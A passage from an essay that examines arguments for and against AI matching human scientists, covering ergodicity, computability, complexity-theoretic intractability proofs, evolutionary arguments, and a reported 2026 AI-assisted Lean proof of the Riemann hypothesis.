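If the machine did well, a supporter could say that it was only acting as if it understood. That is consistent with Searle's position but gives up the claim that the work requires understanding. A supporter could instead say that the machine must be conscious. According to Bishop and Nasuto, the biologist Richard Dawkins reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 after long conversations with Anthropic's AI system Claude, and Seth replied that Dawkins had confused intelligence with consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto also reject the inference from behaviour to consciousness. Their rejection is hard to reconcile with Bishop's earlier explanation of AI errors, because if a kind of work required conscious understanding, doing it well would be evidence of consciousness.

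A more promising answer is that the machine depends on understanding that people already had. Its training data came from scientists who understood their subjects, and other scientists may have chosen its questions and corrected its mistakes. If this answer is right, the machine should do much worse when it has to choose its own questions in areas where people have written little, which researchers can test.

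## Could the mind be physical and still impossible to model?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) repeat the thesis of their 2022 book, that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They call themselves strict materialists, and hold that the mind is entirely physical and that a computer could simulate it if somebody supplied the right equations. They argue that nobody can ever obtain the equations, parameter values and starting conditions that a program would need, not that a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known".

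Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on a distinction between logic systems and complex systems. An engineer can write down equations for a *logic system*, such as a clock or a computer, and predict what it will do. They define a *complex system*, such as a living thing or the weather, as one that takes in energy from outside, never settles into equilibrium, and keeps changing its parts and the ways they interact. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what a human being does.

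They also write that processes nobody can model are not computable. In the logical sense, however, a function may be computable even if nobody can find a program for it, so their argument does not challenge the premise that the mind is computable. They deny that people could ever find the program, and if they are right, AI will not match human scientists even if the mind is computable.

### A bet that grows on average and shrinks for most players

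Their main reason is that human beings and their surroundings are not *ergodic*. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls a thousand times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do a thousand people who each roll once. In symbols, if *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the successive values in one history, and E[*X*] is the average over all possible histories, then as *n* grows

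(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n* → E[*X*]

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who writes about ergodicity in economics. In each round of a bet, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the bet appears to pay 5 per cent a round. But over many rounds a typical player wins about as often as she loses. One win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she loses about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95).

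Suppose many players start with $100 each. After two rounds, a player has $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average has risen to $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money. The average is about $13,000, but the median player has 52 cents and only about 14 per cent of players are ahead.

The bet shows that a group's average can be a very poor prediction of any one member's future. It also shows that a non-ergodic process can be very easy to model, since a few lines of code simulate the bet exactly. Someone who saw only one player's accounts could work out the rule by dividing each round's wealth by the previous round's, which would give 1.5 about half the time and 0.6 the other half. These factors are ergodic even though the player's wealth is not.

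Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple, but reply that it does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack such regular patterns. To support this further claim, they would have to show that nothing in human thought and its surroundings stays steady enough for a program to learn, and the absence of ergodicity does not show this.

### What past data can guarantee

They next apply the idea to machine learning. A developer has *n* examples, each with an input and a correct answer, and a measure, called the loss, of how wrong the program's answer is. Training reduces the average loss over these examples. The developer hopes this average is a good estimate of the expected loss on later cases. Statistical theory supports that hope if the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often in both.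 A program trained on X-rays from one hospital's scanner may do badly at a hospital with a different scanner, because the distribution has changed.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that new cases in human affairs will always include some from outside the distribution of past data, so a model that does well on past data is not guaranteed to do well on future cases.

This is a sound warning to anyone who relies on a trained program, but a missing guarantee does not mean that the program will fail. Human scientists have no guarantee either. Physicists in 1900 had learned their subject from objects much larger than atoms, and many of their expectations about atoms were wrong. They noticed the errors and developed quantum mechanics. An argument that machines fall short of scientists would have to show that machines recover less well from such surprises. The theory of loss and distributions does not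 show this, because it applies to any learner, human or machine.

Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that machines will not "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a word or part of a word. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because language models handle new sentences all the time. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, give an estimate of 13 trillion tokens for the training text of language models in early 2024, which is far too few to include more than a tiny fraction of the possible 20-word English sentences. The prediction might still be true of new kinds of problem, but that is harder to test.

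In their 2022 book, they similarly claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to reply suitably in any given conversation. The computer scientist William Rapaport reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He remarks that ChatGPT arguably gives such replies, although he does not think it understands them.

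### Three objections to simulating a brain

Deutsch's principle, that a universal machine can simulate every finite physical system, brains included, looks like an answer to all this. Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections:

1. The principle is a conjecture. Physics provides only incomplete models of nature, and most of these suit artificial or highly idealised settings.
2. A simulation would need the equations and the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.
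3. Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system. It would not predict what happens in an open environment.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the principle is unproven. Their second objection also holds for a simulation that follows every particle, since nobody could measure a brain in that much detail. But scientific skill survives constant small disturbances in the brain, so a simulation may not need that much detail. They anticipate this point and argue that human behaviour needs the whole system to work, citing the effects of brain disease and intoxication. These cases show that some details matter, but not that all of them do, and a modeller would have to find out which.

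The third objection sets too high a standard for the simulation. A living scientist's brain also follows one history, and she cannot predict an open environment either. To match her, a simulated scientist would only need to cope with surprises as well as she does.

Defenders of neural networks have a different argument, based on the universal approximation theorem. It states that a large enough network can match any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that the theorem proves only that such a network exists, not that training will find it. They add that the theorem concerns a fixed function, whereas human circumstances keep changing. But a function can take a person's whole history as part of its input, so a fixed function can give different responses to the same question as that person gains experience.

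### How good does the model have to be?

Rapaport notes that saying complex systems "cannot" be modelled could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model them or that no possible method could. The book asserts the second and compares it to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, but Rapaport finds no such proof there. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that modelling these systems would require. Rapaport replies that our distant ancestors could not have imagined calculus. He also notes that a complex-systems textbook the book relies on describes such systems as "algorithmic".

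Landgrebe and Smith now accept that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, but say that the models are unobtainable in practice. This is a claim about difficulty, so their conclusion that no machine will *ever* have general intelligence needs evidence that the obstacle is permanent, which a list of today's failures cannot provide. Extreme difficulty could still hold AI back for a very long time.

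Rapaport's other objection is that a machine does not need a perfect model of a brain. Copying what a brain achieves is different from copying how it does it. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still do not understand feathers. Human ability also covers a range, so a machine only has to get within it. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but Rapaport would be satisfied if they had fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

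Landgrebe and Smith doubt that the human mind can create mathematics that can model a complex system as a whole. If they are right, no human scientist has ever produced such a model, and a machine could match human scientists without producing one. Much of science consists of partial models, and experimenters often make these work by creating the kind of artificial setting in which Landgrebe and Smith say physics does well.

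In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon replies to another argument in the book, which he reconstructs as follows. The world is full of systems no computer can model accurately, yet people cope with it. If brains were computers, they could cope only by modelling those systems accurately. So brains are not computers.

He grants the first premise for the sake of argument and asks what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models would, people do not cope. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and travellers pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because nobody can tell whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now. If "cope" means only muddling through, simple rules of thumb may be enough, and computers can follow those.

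Simon's examples come from everyday life, where rough solutions are good enough. It is less clear whether rules of thumb also explain how a scientist picks a promising hypothesis, and he does not claim to have shown that they do. He says only that it is very hard to name an intellectual ability that any alternative anyone can describe would support better than computation could.

### Brains that nobody designed

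Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and this is what they mean by intelligence. But a physicist's brain has had a great deal of preparation, through hundreds of millions of years of evolution and twenty years or more of upbringing and education, even if none of it was for the particular problem in front of her.

Evolution produced the human brain without a mathematical model of it. Genes varied at random, and animals with more useful nervous systems left more descendants. So a system that copes with a changing world can be made without anyone knowing how to model it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution produced organisms, which did not require finding an algorithm. But they do not claim that a brain's behaviour is beyond computation once its dynamics are known. So on their own view, a program with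 the same abilities may well exist, and a blind search might find it.

Training a neural network is a search of this kind, because developers choose a measure of success instead of writing equations for the skill they want. Landgrebe and Smith call the result a huge implicit model and object that it reflects only past data. Natural selection also adapted species only to past conditions, and most of them are extinct. But some evolved the ability to learn during their lives, which let them deal with things their ancestors had never met.

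Bishop and Nasuto describe recent experiments on learning in *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled pond organism with no nervous system. It contracts when disturbed, but becomes less likely to contract if the disturbance keeps recurring. They point out that the cell runs no program, because its learning consists of chemical changes to its receptor proteins. A program could nevertheless reproduce the behaviour by lowering the probability of contraction after each disturbance and letting it recover with rest.

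The comparison with evolution does support the narrower criticism that a network whose connections stay fixed after training lacks one of the ways a brain adjusts to new circumstances. This is a weakness of a training method, and developers can let a program keep learning while people use it. Evolution also took far more time than any engineer has, so its success does not show that engineers could find an equally able program in a practical amount of time.

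### Skills without rules and theories without data

Simon relates the idea of coping to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, author of *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). As Simon summarises him, Dreyfus argued that a computer may know *that* something is so but will never know *how* to do something. A learner may begin with explicit instructions, but an experienced cyclist stays upright by responding to the road and usually cannot say what rule she follows. Similarly, an experienced chemist may see that a reaction is going wrong before she can say why.

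This was a serious problem for programmers who tried to build intelligence by writing down facts and rules, but it is much less of a problem for trained networks. AlphaGo learned to recognise promising moves without being given a rule for doing so. Its network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about Go. Dreyfus's argument therefore counts against one way of building AI, but a skill can still be computable even if the person who has it cannot state any rule for it.

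In 2021, Erik Larson made a related claim that computers can do deduction and induction but will never do abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. Rapaport cites work on abduction programs from as early as 1993. Those programs show that computers can do some abduction, though not that they can choose hypotheses as well as a scientist.

Felin and Holweg, who study management and strategy, make a similar claim about new ideas. They describe AI as backward-looking and imitative because it predicts from existing data. People, in their view, form causal theories and then intervene to produce new data. They call the gap between what someone believes and what the existing data support "data-belief asymmetry", and their main example is heavier-than-air flight.

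In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced much less lift than published figures had led them to expect. They built a wind tunnel, tested well over a hundred small model wings and made their own tables, and in 1903 they flew. A program that only predicted what an expert of 1901 would write might well have repeated the experts' doubts about flight.

But people often hold beliefs against the evidence, and most such beliefs turn out to be wrong. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also had theories that went beyond their data. Unlike them, the Wrights broke the problem into parts and tested each one, and nothing in this method is obviously beyond a program. AlphaZero, for example, produced its own data by playing chess against itself. Its task was easier than the Wrights' because the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas an aircraft designer has to build something and try it.

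Felin and Holweg also compare how children and machines learn language. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or about 36.5 million in five years. A language model's 13 trillion training tokens are about 350,000 times as many. This is good evidence that people learn differently and from far less data, although a child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions. It does not rule out a program that could learn the way people do.

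They reject the computational theory of mind but are more cautious about machines, describing the human use of theory as "not easily replicable" by AI. Their argument is mainly a criticism of systems trained to predict existing text and does not address the computability premise.

### The argument from living bodies

Bishop and Nasuto mostly argue against machine consciousness, but they also write that if consciousness itself affects what people do, no system that only computes can do everything a conscious person can. They conclude that computation alone cannot replicate human intelligence "across all domains of human life and activity". They grant, however, that the output of language models is often indistinguishable from the work of competent people. Their conclusion is about full human equivalence, and a machine could match human scientists at science without it.

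Bishop and Nasuto mention several proposals for how consciousness might have effects of its own, which they treat as possible rather than established. For example, Karl Popper and John Eccles suggested that the mind influences whether a neuron releases its chemical signal, which is partly a matter of chance. Even if one of these proposals is correct, a program might still be able to reproduce the effects. A heart affects the rest of the body, and computers simulate hearts. The argument would threaten the computability premise only if consciousness improved people's intellectual performance in a way that no computation could reproduce.

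Bishop and Nasuto base their claim that the mind is impossible to model on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Someone outside a machine makes and arranges its parts, whereas a living cell's own activity makes and repairs the parts that carry out that activity. Rosen called this property of cells "closure to efficient causation". According to Bishop and Nasuto, Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie proved that a system either has this closure completely or lacks it, and that adding parts to a mechanism cannot produce it.

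If the proof is correct, it shows that a simulated organism is not alive, because the simulation does not make and repair its own hardware. But a computer that technicians repair can still find an error in a calculation. To show that this limits scientific skill, Bishop and Nasuto would need to identify research that only a self-producing system can do, but they describe the abilities they consider inaccessible to computers only in general terms.

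They illustrate the proof with a comparison from geometry. Short straight lines can follow any continuous curve as closely as anyone likes, yet the curve never becomes straight. They argue that biologists can likewise describe every part of an organism as a mechanism, although the whole is not one. But the straight lines still give the height of the curve at any point, as accurately as needed.

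## If the mind is computable, can an equally able program be found in practice?

A program that matches a scientist could be short and fast and still be extremely hard to find. A password takes a second to type, but a stranger may need longer than the age of the universe to guess it. So even if the mind is computable, AI might never match human scientists, because nobody finds the right program.

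In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published what they called a formal proof that learning such a program from data is intractable. Optimists reply that neural networks have already handled problems with far more possible answers than there are atoms in the universe, and that evolution produced human brains without any plan.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

Suppose you are choosing which of *n* people to invite to a party, and you have a list of conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". You want to know whether any guest list meets all of them. You could try every guest list, but each person is either in or out, so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> lists, and each extra person doubles the work. This is exponential growth. With polynomial growth, the work increases only as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. A computer that does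 a billion steps a second would need these times:

| People | *n*<sup>3</sup> steps | 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | a millionth of a second | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | about a ten-thousandth of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | a thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. Nobody knows of such a method for the guest-list problem, known formally as satisfiability. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast program can check a proposed solution. It is also NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that satisfiability has no polynomial-time method, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is unproved.

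NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every correct method is slow on some sets of conditions, but a given method may still be fast on the set you have. For example, the problem is easy when each condition mentions at most two people. If you must invite Ann or Bob, leaving Ann out forces you to invite Bob, which may force another choice. A computer can quickly follow these chains to see whether they lead to a contradiction.

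Anyone who uses NP-hardness to argue that AI will fail has to show that the problem AI faces is one of the hard cases. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly describe fully general methods as problems grow without limit. That claim is too strong, since some problems seem to be hard in nearly every case, and modern encryption depends on them.

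Jerry Fodor doubted that rules can capture judgements of relevance. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) restates this doubt as the claim that working out exactly what is relevant is computationally intractable in general. The weakness in this argument is that Fodor did not claim that people always get the exact answer, so a machine would not need to either in order to match them.

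### The Ingenia theorem

The supposed proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is computation and that a program with human abilities therefore exists. They then imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to find one by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia has data on human behaviour with no errors or bias, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

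They call Ingenia's problem AI-by-Learning:

- **Given:** a number *K*, and a way to draw samples from a distribution *D*. Each sample is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it.
- **Task:** find a program of length at most *K* for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least *δ*(*n*), satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

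Here *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. The fraction |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| is how often a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like. The quantities *δ* and *ε* can be small, but as *n* grows they must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

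This is a very low standard. Suppose that in each situation people might choose any of 10 behaviours out of 1,000 possible ones. A random choice would then be human-like 1 per cent of the time. If *n* is 1,000 and *ε* is 1/*n*, Ingenia's program has to be human-like only 1.1 per cent of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, by relating it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a source produces strings of *n* binary digits and labels each string 0 or 1. You know in advance that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to find out which is true. A theorem that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 shows that this problem is intractable.

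The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give M its strings as if they were situations and its labels as if they were behaviours.
3. M produces a program. Test the program on new samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. Otherwise none does.
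6. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible. So M does not exist.

Strictly, the last step needs an unproved assumption like P ≠ NP, though most computer scientists would accept it.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a substantial part of it, such as reasoning or problem-solving. They call existing systems "decoys", which seem human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. They also argue that engineers cannot avoid the difficulty by building a mind in pieces, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole.

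### Which data does the theorem cover?

The proof uses *D* in two senses. In the description of Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In step 2, *D* is an arbitrary source of samples that may have nothing to do with people. M might learn human behaviour well and still fail completely on these samples, in which case the proof does not work.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) identified this mistake, and the journal that had published the theorem later published his reply. He points out that the full proof assumes that M works for every distribution. With that assumption the reasoning can be valid, but it shows only that no fast method learns every function that a fast program can compute. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

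His simplest argument is that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", the mathematics stays the same, so learning to label photographs should be intractable too. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to do this well on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. The proof would apply equally to the trivial task of learning whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

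The proof does restrict *D* in one way, by requiring that a fast program be able to generate the samples. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows sources that are nothing like people. For example, each "behaviour" could be the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be practically impossible to reverse.

A defender might answer that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, so parts of human behaviour are unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that the algorithms people carry out in practice differ much from those programmers have already written. Learning the behaviour may also be much easier if the training data include the person's written working. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, no method can predict what the person writes, but a machine doesn't need to predict it to match a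 scientist, because her colleagues can't predict it either.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make some patterns easier for a learning method to pick up. The network that learned ImageNet searched every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. A method with no inductive biases has no advantage over any other on problems in general, but one with the right biases can learn a structured problem quickly.

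Van Rooij and colleagues say that their theorem gives a lower limit on the real difficulty, since real engineers have worse data than Ingenia. This doesn't follow, because Ingenia also has to cope with every possible distribution, which makes the problem harder than the real one in that respect.

I think Guerzhoy's objection shows that the theorem does not establish its conclusion for human minds. He does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable should give a reason to expect the search to succeed in a realistic time.

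Even a repaired theorem would be about imitating people, not matching what they achieve. AlphaZero learned chess by being rewarded for good results, not for playing like a human. Developers could similarly train a program to find proofs by rewarding it whenever a proof checker accepts one. The program would not need samples of what mathematicians do, so it would not be solving Ingenia's problem.

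### Hassabis's conjecture

In his Nobel Prize lecture, Demis Hassabis proposed that any pattern in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modeled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. If he is right and a scientist's abilities count as a natural pattern, a learning program could acquire them in a practical amount of time.

He defends the conjecture in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. An average protein could fold into roughly 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, far more than the 10<sup>170</sup> positions in Go, so no computer could examine them all. Like AlphaGo, AlphaFold succeeded by learning which possibilities were plausible and searching only among those. Hassabis thinks this works in nature because natural things have been through something like selection. Animals have evolved, weather has worn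 mountains into shape, and the planets have stayed in stable orbits. He argues that things that last through such processes have structure that a neural network can learn.

AlphaFold's success does show that an enormous number of possibilities need not make a problem hard. A shuffled pack of 200 numbered cards, for example, can be in about 10<sup>375</sup> orders, far more than the number of possible shapes for a protein, but a child can sort them.

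Proteins are a better example than cards because the general problem does seem to be hard. Computer scientists have proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in some simplified models, yet real proteins fold within milliseconds, probably because they are not worst cases. A protein that folded into a different shape each time would usually be of little use to an organism, so natural selection would tend to remove it. This fits Hassabis's idea well, and van Rooij and colleagues overlooked this possibility when they let *D* be arbitrary.

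Hassabis also argues that if proteins fold so quickly, an ordinary computer should be able to mimic whatever they do. This argument is weaker because simulating some quantum systems on an ordinary computer may be intractable, though there is little evidence that thinking depends on such systems.

He goes further in Hassabis and Manyika, where he suspects that P ≠ NP but suggests that "precompute" may complicate the picture. Developers do a massive amount of computing in advance, during training, and the trained network can then seemingly give nearly optimal answers in polynomial time. But polynomial time describes how work grows as problems get larger without limit. Go has a board of fixed size, and AlphaFold's accuracy on natural proteins doesn't show how accurate it would be on arbitrary chains of any length. Computer scientists also have a good reason to count work done in advance. If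 they ignored it, every finite problem would be easy, because a giant lookup table could hold the answers.

The conjecture is also hard to test, because Hassabis has not said exactly what a natural pattern is. He allows that chaotic systems could be difficult to model, and says that learning may not work for man-made or abstract problems, such as factoring large numbers, unless the numbers contain undiscovered patterns. He and some colleagues have been considering whether the problems that neural networks can solve form a new class in complexity theory. Until someone defines that class, Hassabis could treat each failure as another exception.

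Scientific skill might be one of these exceptions. Brains evolved, but mathematics and theoretical physics deal with abstract objects, and their methods are at most a few thousand years old. However, Hassabis suspects that numbers contain quite a lot of structure, because people developed mathematics to describe a structured world.

The problems that DeepMind solved were also ones that suited its methods. Hassabis looks for three features in a problem:

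- It involves searching a huge space of combinations.
- There are enough data to learn what that space is like, or a simulator that can produce more.
- There is a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as winning a game or reducing a protein's energy.

Parts of science have all three. A mathematician looking for a proof is searching a huge space, and a proof checker can determine whether she has succeeded. But nobody can write down a score for which theorems are worth proving, the best examples of such choices are rare, and it may take decades to find out whether a choice was good. AlphaFold and AlphaGo therefore give little evidence about whether a program can learn to make these choices.

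### What evolution shows about the search

Evolution, a blind process, has already produced scientists. Engineers can understand what they are doing and aim at a goal, so it seems they should be able to find a program as able as a human scientist.

This argument does not depend on any theory of how learning works. It also suggests an answer to a puzzle about the Ingenia theorem. Every child learns to behave like a human from a few years of messy experience, so the task cannot be intractable for a learner with a child's brain. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution gave children the right inductive biases. The question would then be how hard those biases are to find.

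In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examine an objection to the evolutionary argument. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one Earth-like planet in 10<sup>20</sup>. If the universe is large enough, it still evolves somewhere, and every observer lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. Observers would see the same thing if evolution nearly always succeeded, so we may be unable to infer anything from our own existence about how hard the search was. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

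Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves on a thousand times as many planets, there are about a thousand times as many observers, so this rule strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Critics object that it would also make us nearly certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains a vast number of observers. Under a rival rule, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. Whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely, you would then expect to live on a planet where it evolved, so your existence favours neither theory.

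Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that holds even under the less favourable rule. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lines of descent develop the same ability. Octopuses, crows and elephants can all solve difficult problems. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. People must have evolved on any planet where people ask this question, but clever octopuses need not have, so their existence suggests that a fair amount of intelligence evolves quite easily once animals have simple nervous systems.

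This evidence has two gaps. The step from an ape's intelligence to a scientist's might still be extremely unlikely, since it has happened only once. The worm-like ancestor might also have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and the selection effect could hide that luck.

Timing provides another kind of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in the 1980s that if a step usually takes far longer than a planet remains habitable, then on the rare planets where it happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the period available. On Earth, that period for the last step began with the first apes, perhaps 20 million years ago, and will end when the planet becomes too hot for complex life, perhaps a billion years from now. People appeared in roughly the first 2 per cent of it. That would be a surprising coincidence if the step were extremely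 unlikely, but not if it were fairly easy. The dates are rough, though, and coincidences of this size do happen.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper argues from evolution against claims that human-level language is intractable. He says that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures that talk, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps hidden by a selection effect. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in such an event. But his own criticism of the Ingenia theorem suggests a simpler explanation. P ≠ NP implies only that some cases of certain problems are hard, and producing talking animals on one planet may not have been a hard case.

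Even if evolution's success was not a fluke, engineers might lack the computing power for a similar search. Evolution acted on an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an Alignment Forum entry, reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that computers would need more than a century of progress at the rate of Moore's law to match the computation involved in evolution. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

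Engineers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. Mutations are random, and natural selection only roughly separates the helpful ones from the harmful ones. Neural network training calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections at once to reduce it. Engineers can also copy features of real brains, combine good ideas from unrelated designs, and use no computation on legs or immune systems. If life's unlikely steps came early, such as the origin of the first cell, engineers don't have to repeat them. Nobody knows how much of evolution's work these shortcuts save.

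## What do AI results in mathematics and science show about the claim?

In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Arguments about how hard it is to find a program that can do this matter less now that one has been found. The results are direct evidence about whether AI can match human scientists, but only indirect evidence about whether the mind is computable, because a program can reach a mathematician's result without working the way her mind does.

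### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get bigger. A formula that mathematicians proved in 1896 estimates how many primes lie below any given number, but the true count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The size of the error depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which are pairs of ordinary numbers that can be plotted as points on a plane. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros lie on one vertical line, apart from an easily understood set at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If he was right, the error is as small as possible. Computers had confirmed by 2021 that trillions of zeros lie on the line, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could never prove the conjecture.

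On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, the program used to verify that Quine's New Foundations is consistent. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

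The volunteers and organisations behind Lean certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for their confidence:

1. The statement is the right one. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in number theory had examined.
2. The code runs. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
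3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, some of them by outside programmers working in other programming languages, accepted it.

Two of the checkers have formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. An error in Alpöge's proof would have to get past all the checkers.

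Koellner used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, to show how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. The hypothesis has since been settled, but Goldbach's conjecture would work equally well as an example, because a finite calculation could refute it too.

Alpöge did part of the work himself. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* describes a four-page note in which he says he chose the approach, steering towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, supplying key steps that included the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. He admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

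Other work had also brought the proof closer. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regarded as an important step towards the full proof. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he never expected to see even that result in his lifetime, and calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

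A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a draft of about 900 pages written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, a person and an AI system reached the same famous result at about the same time.

Nobody fully understands Claude's proof yet, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. But the proof is becoming easier to study. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One has about 300,000 lines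 and aims to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it passed independent checks too. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has used several AI systems to help write a 265-page account of the proof's ideas, though the account still has gaps.

A search through all possible proofs would never have found even the shorter version. With just two options for each of its 76,000 lines, there would be more than 10<sup>22,000</sup> combinations. Gödel's theorem did not settle whether a practical search could find the proofs that mathematicians care about most. Such a search has now found one of them, with some human guidance.

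### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

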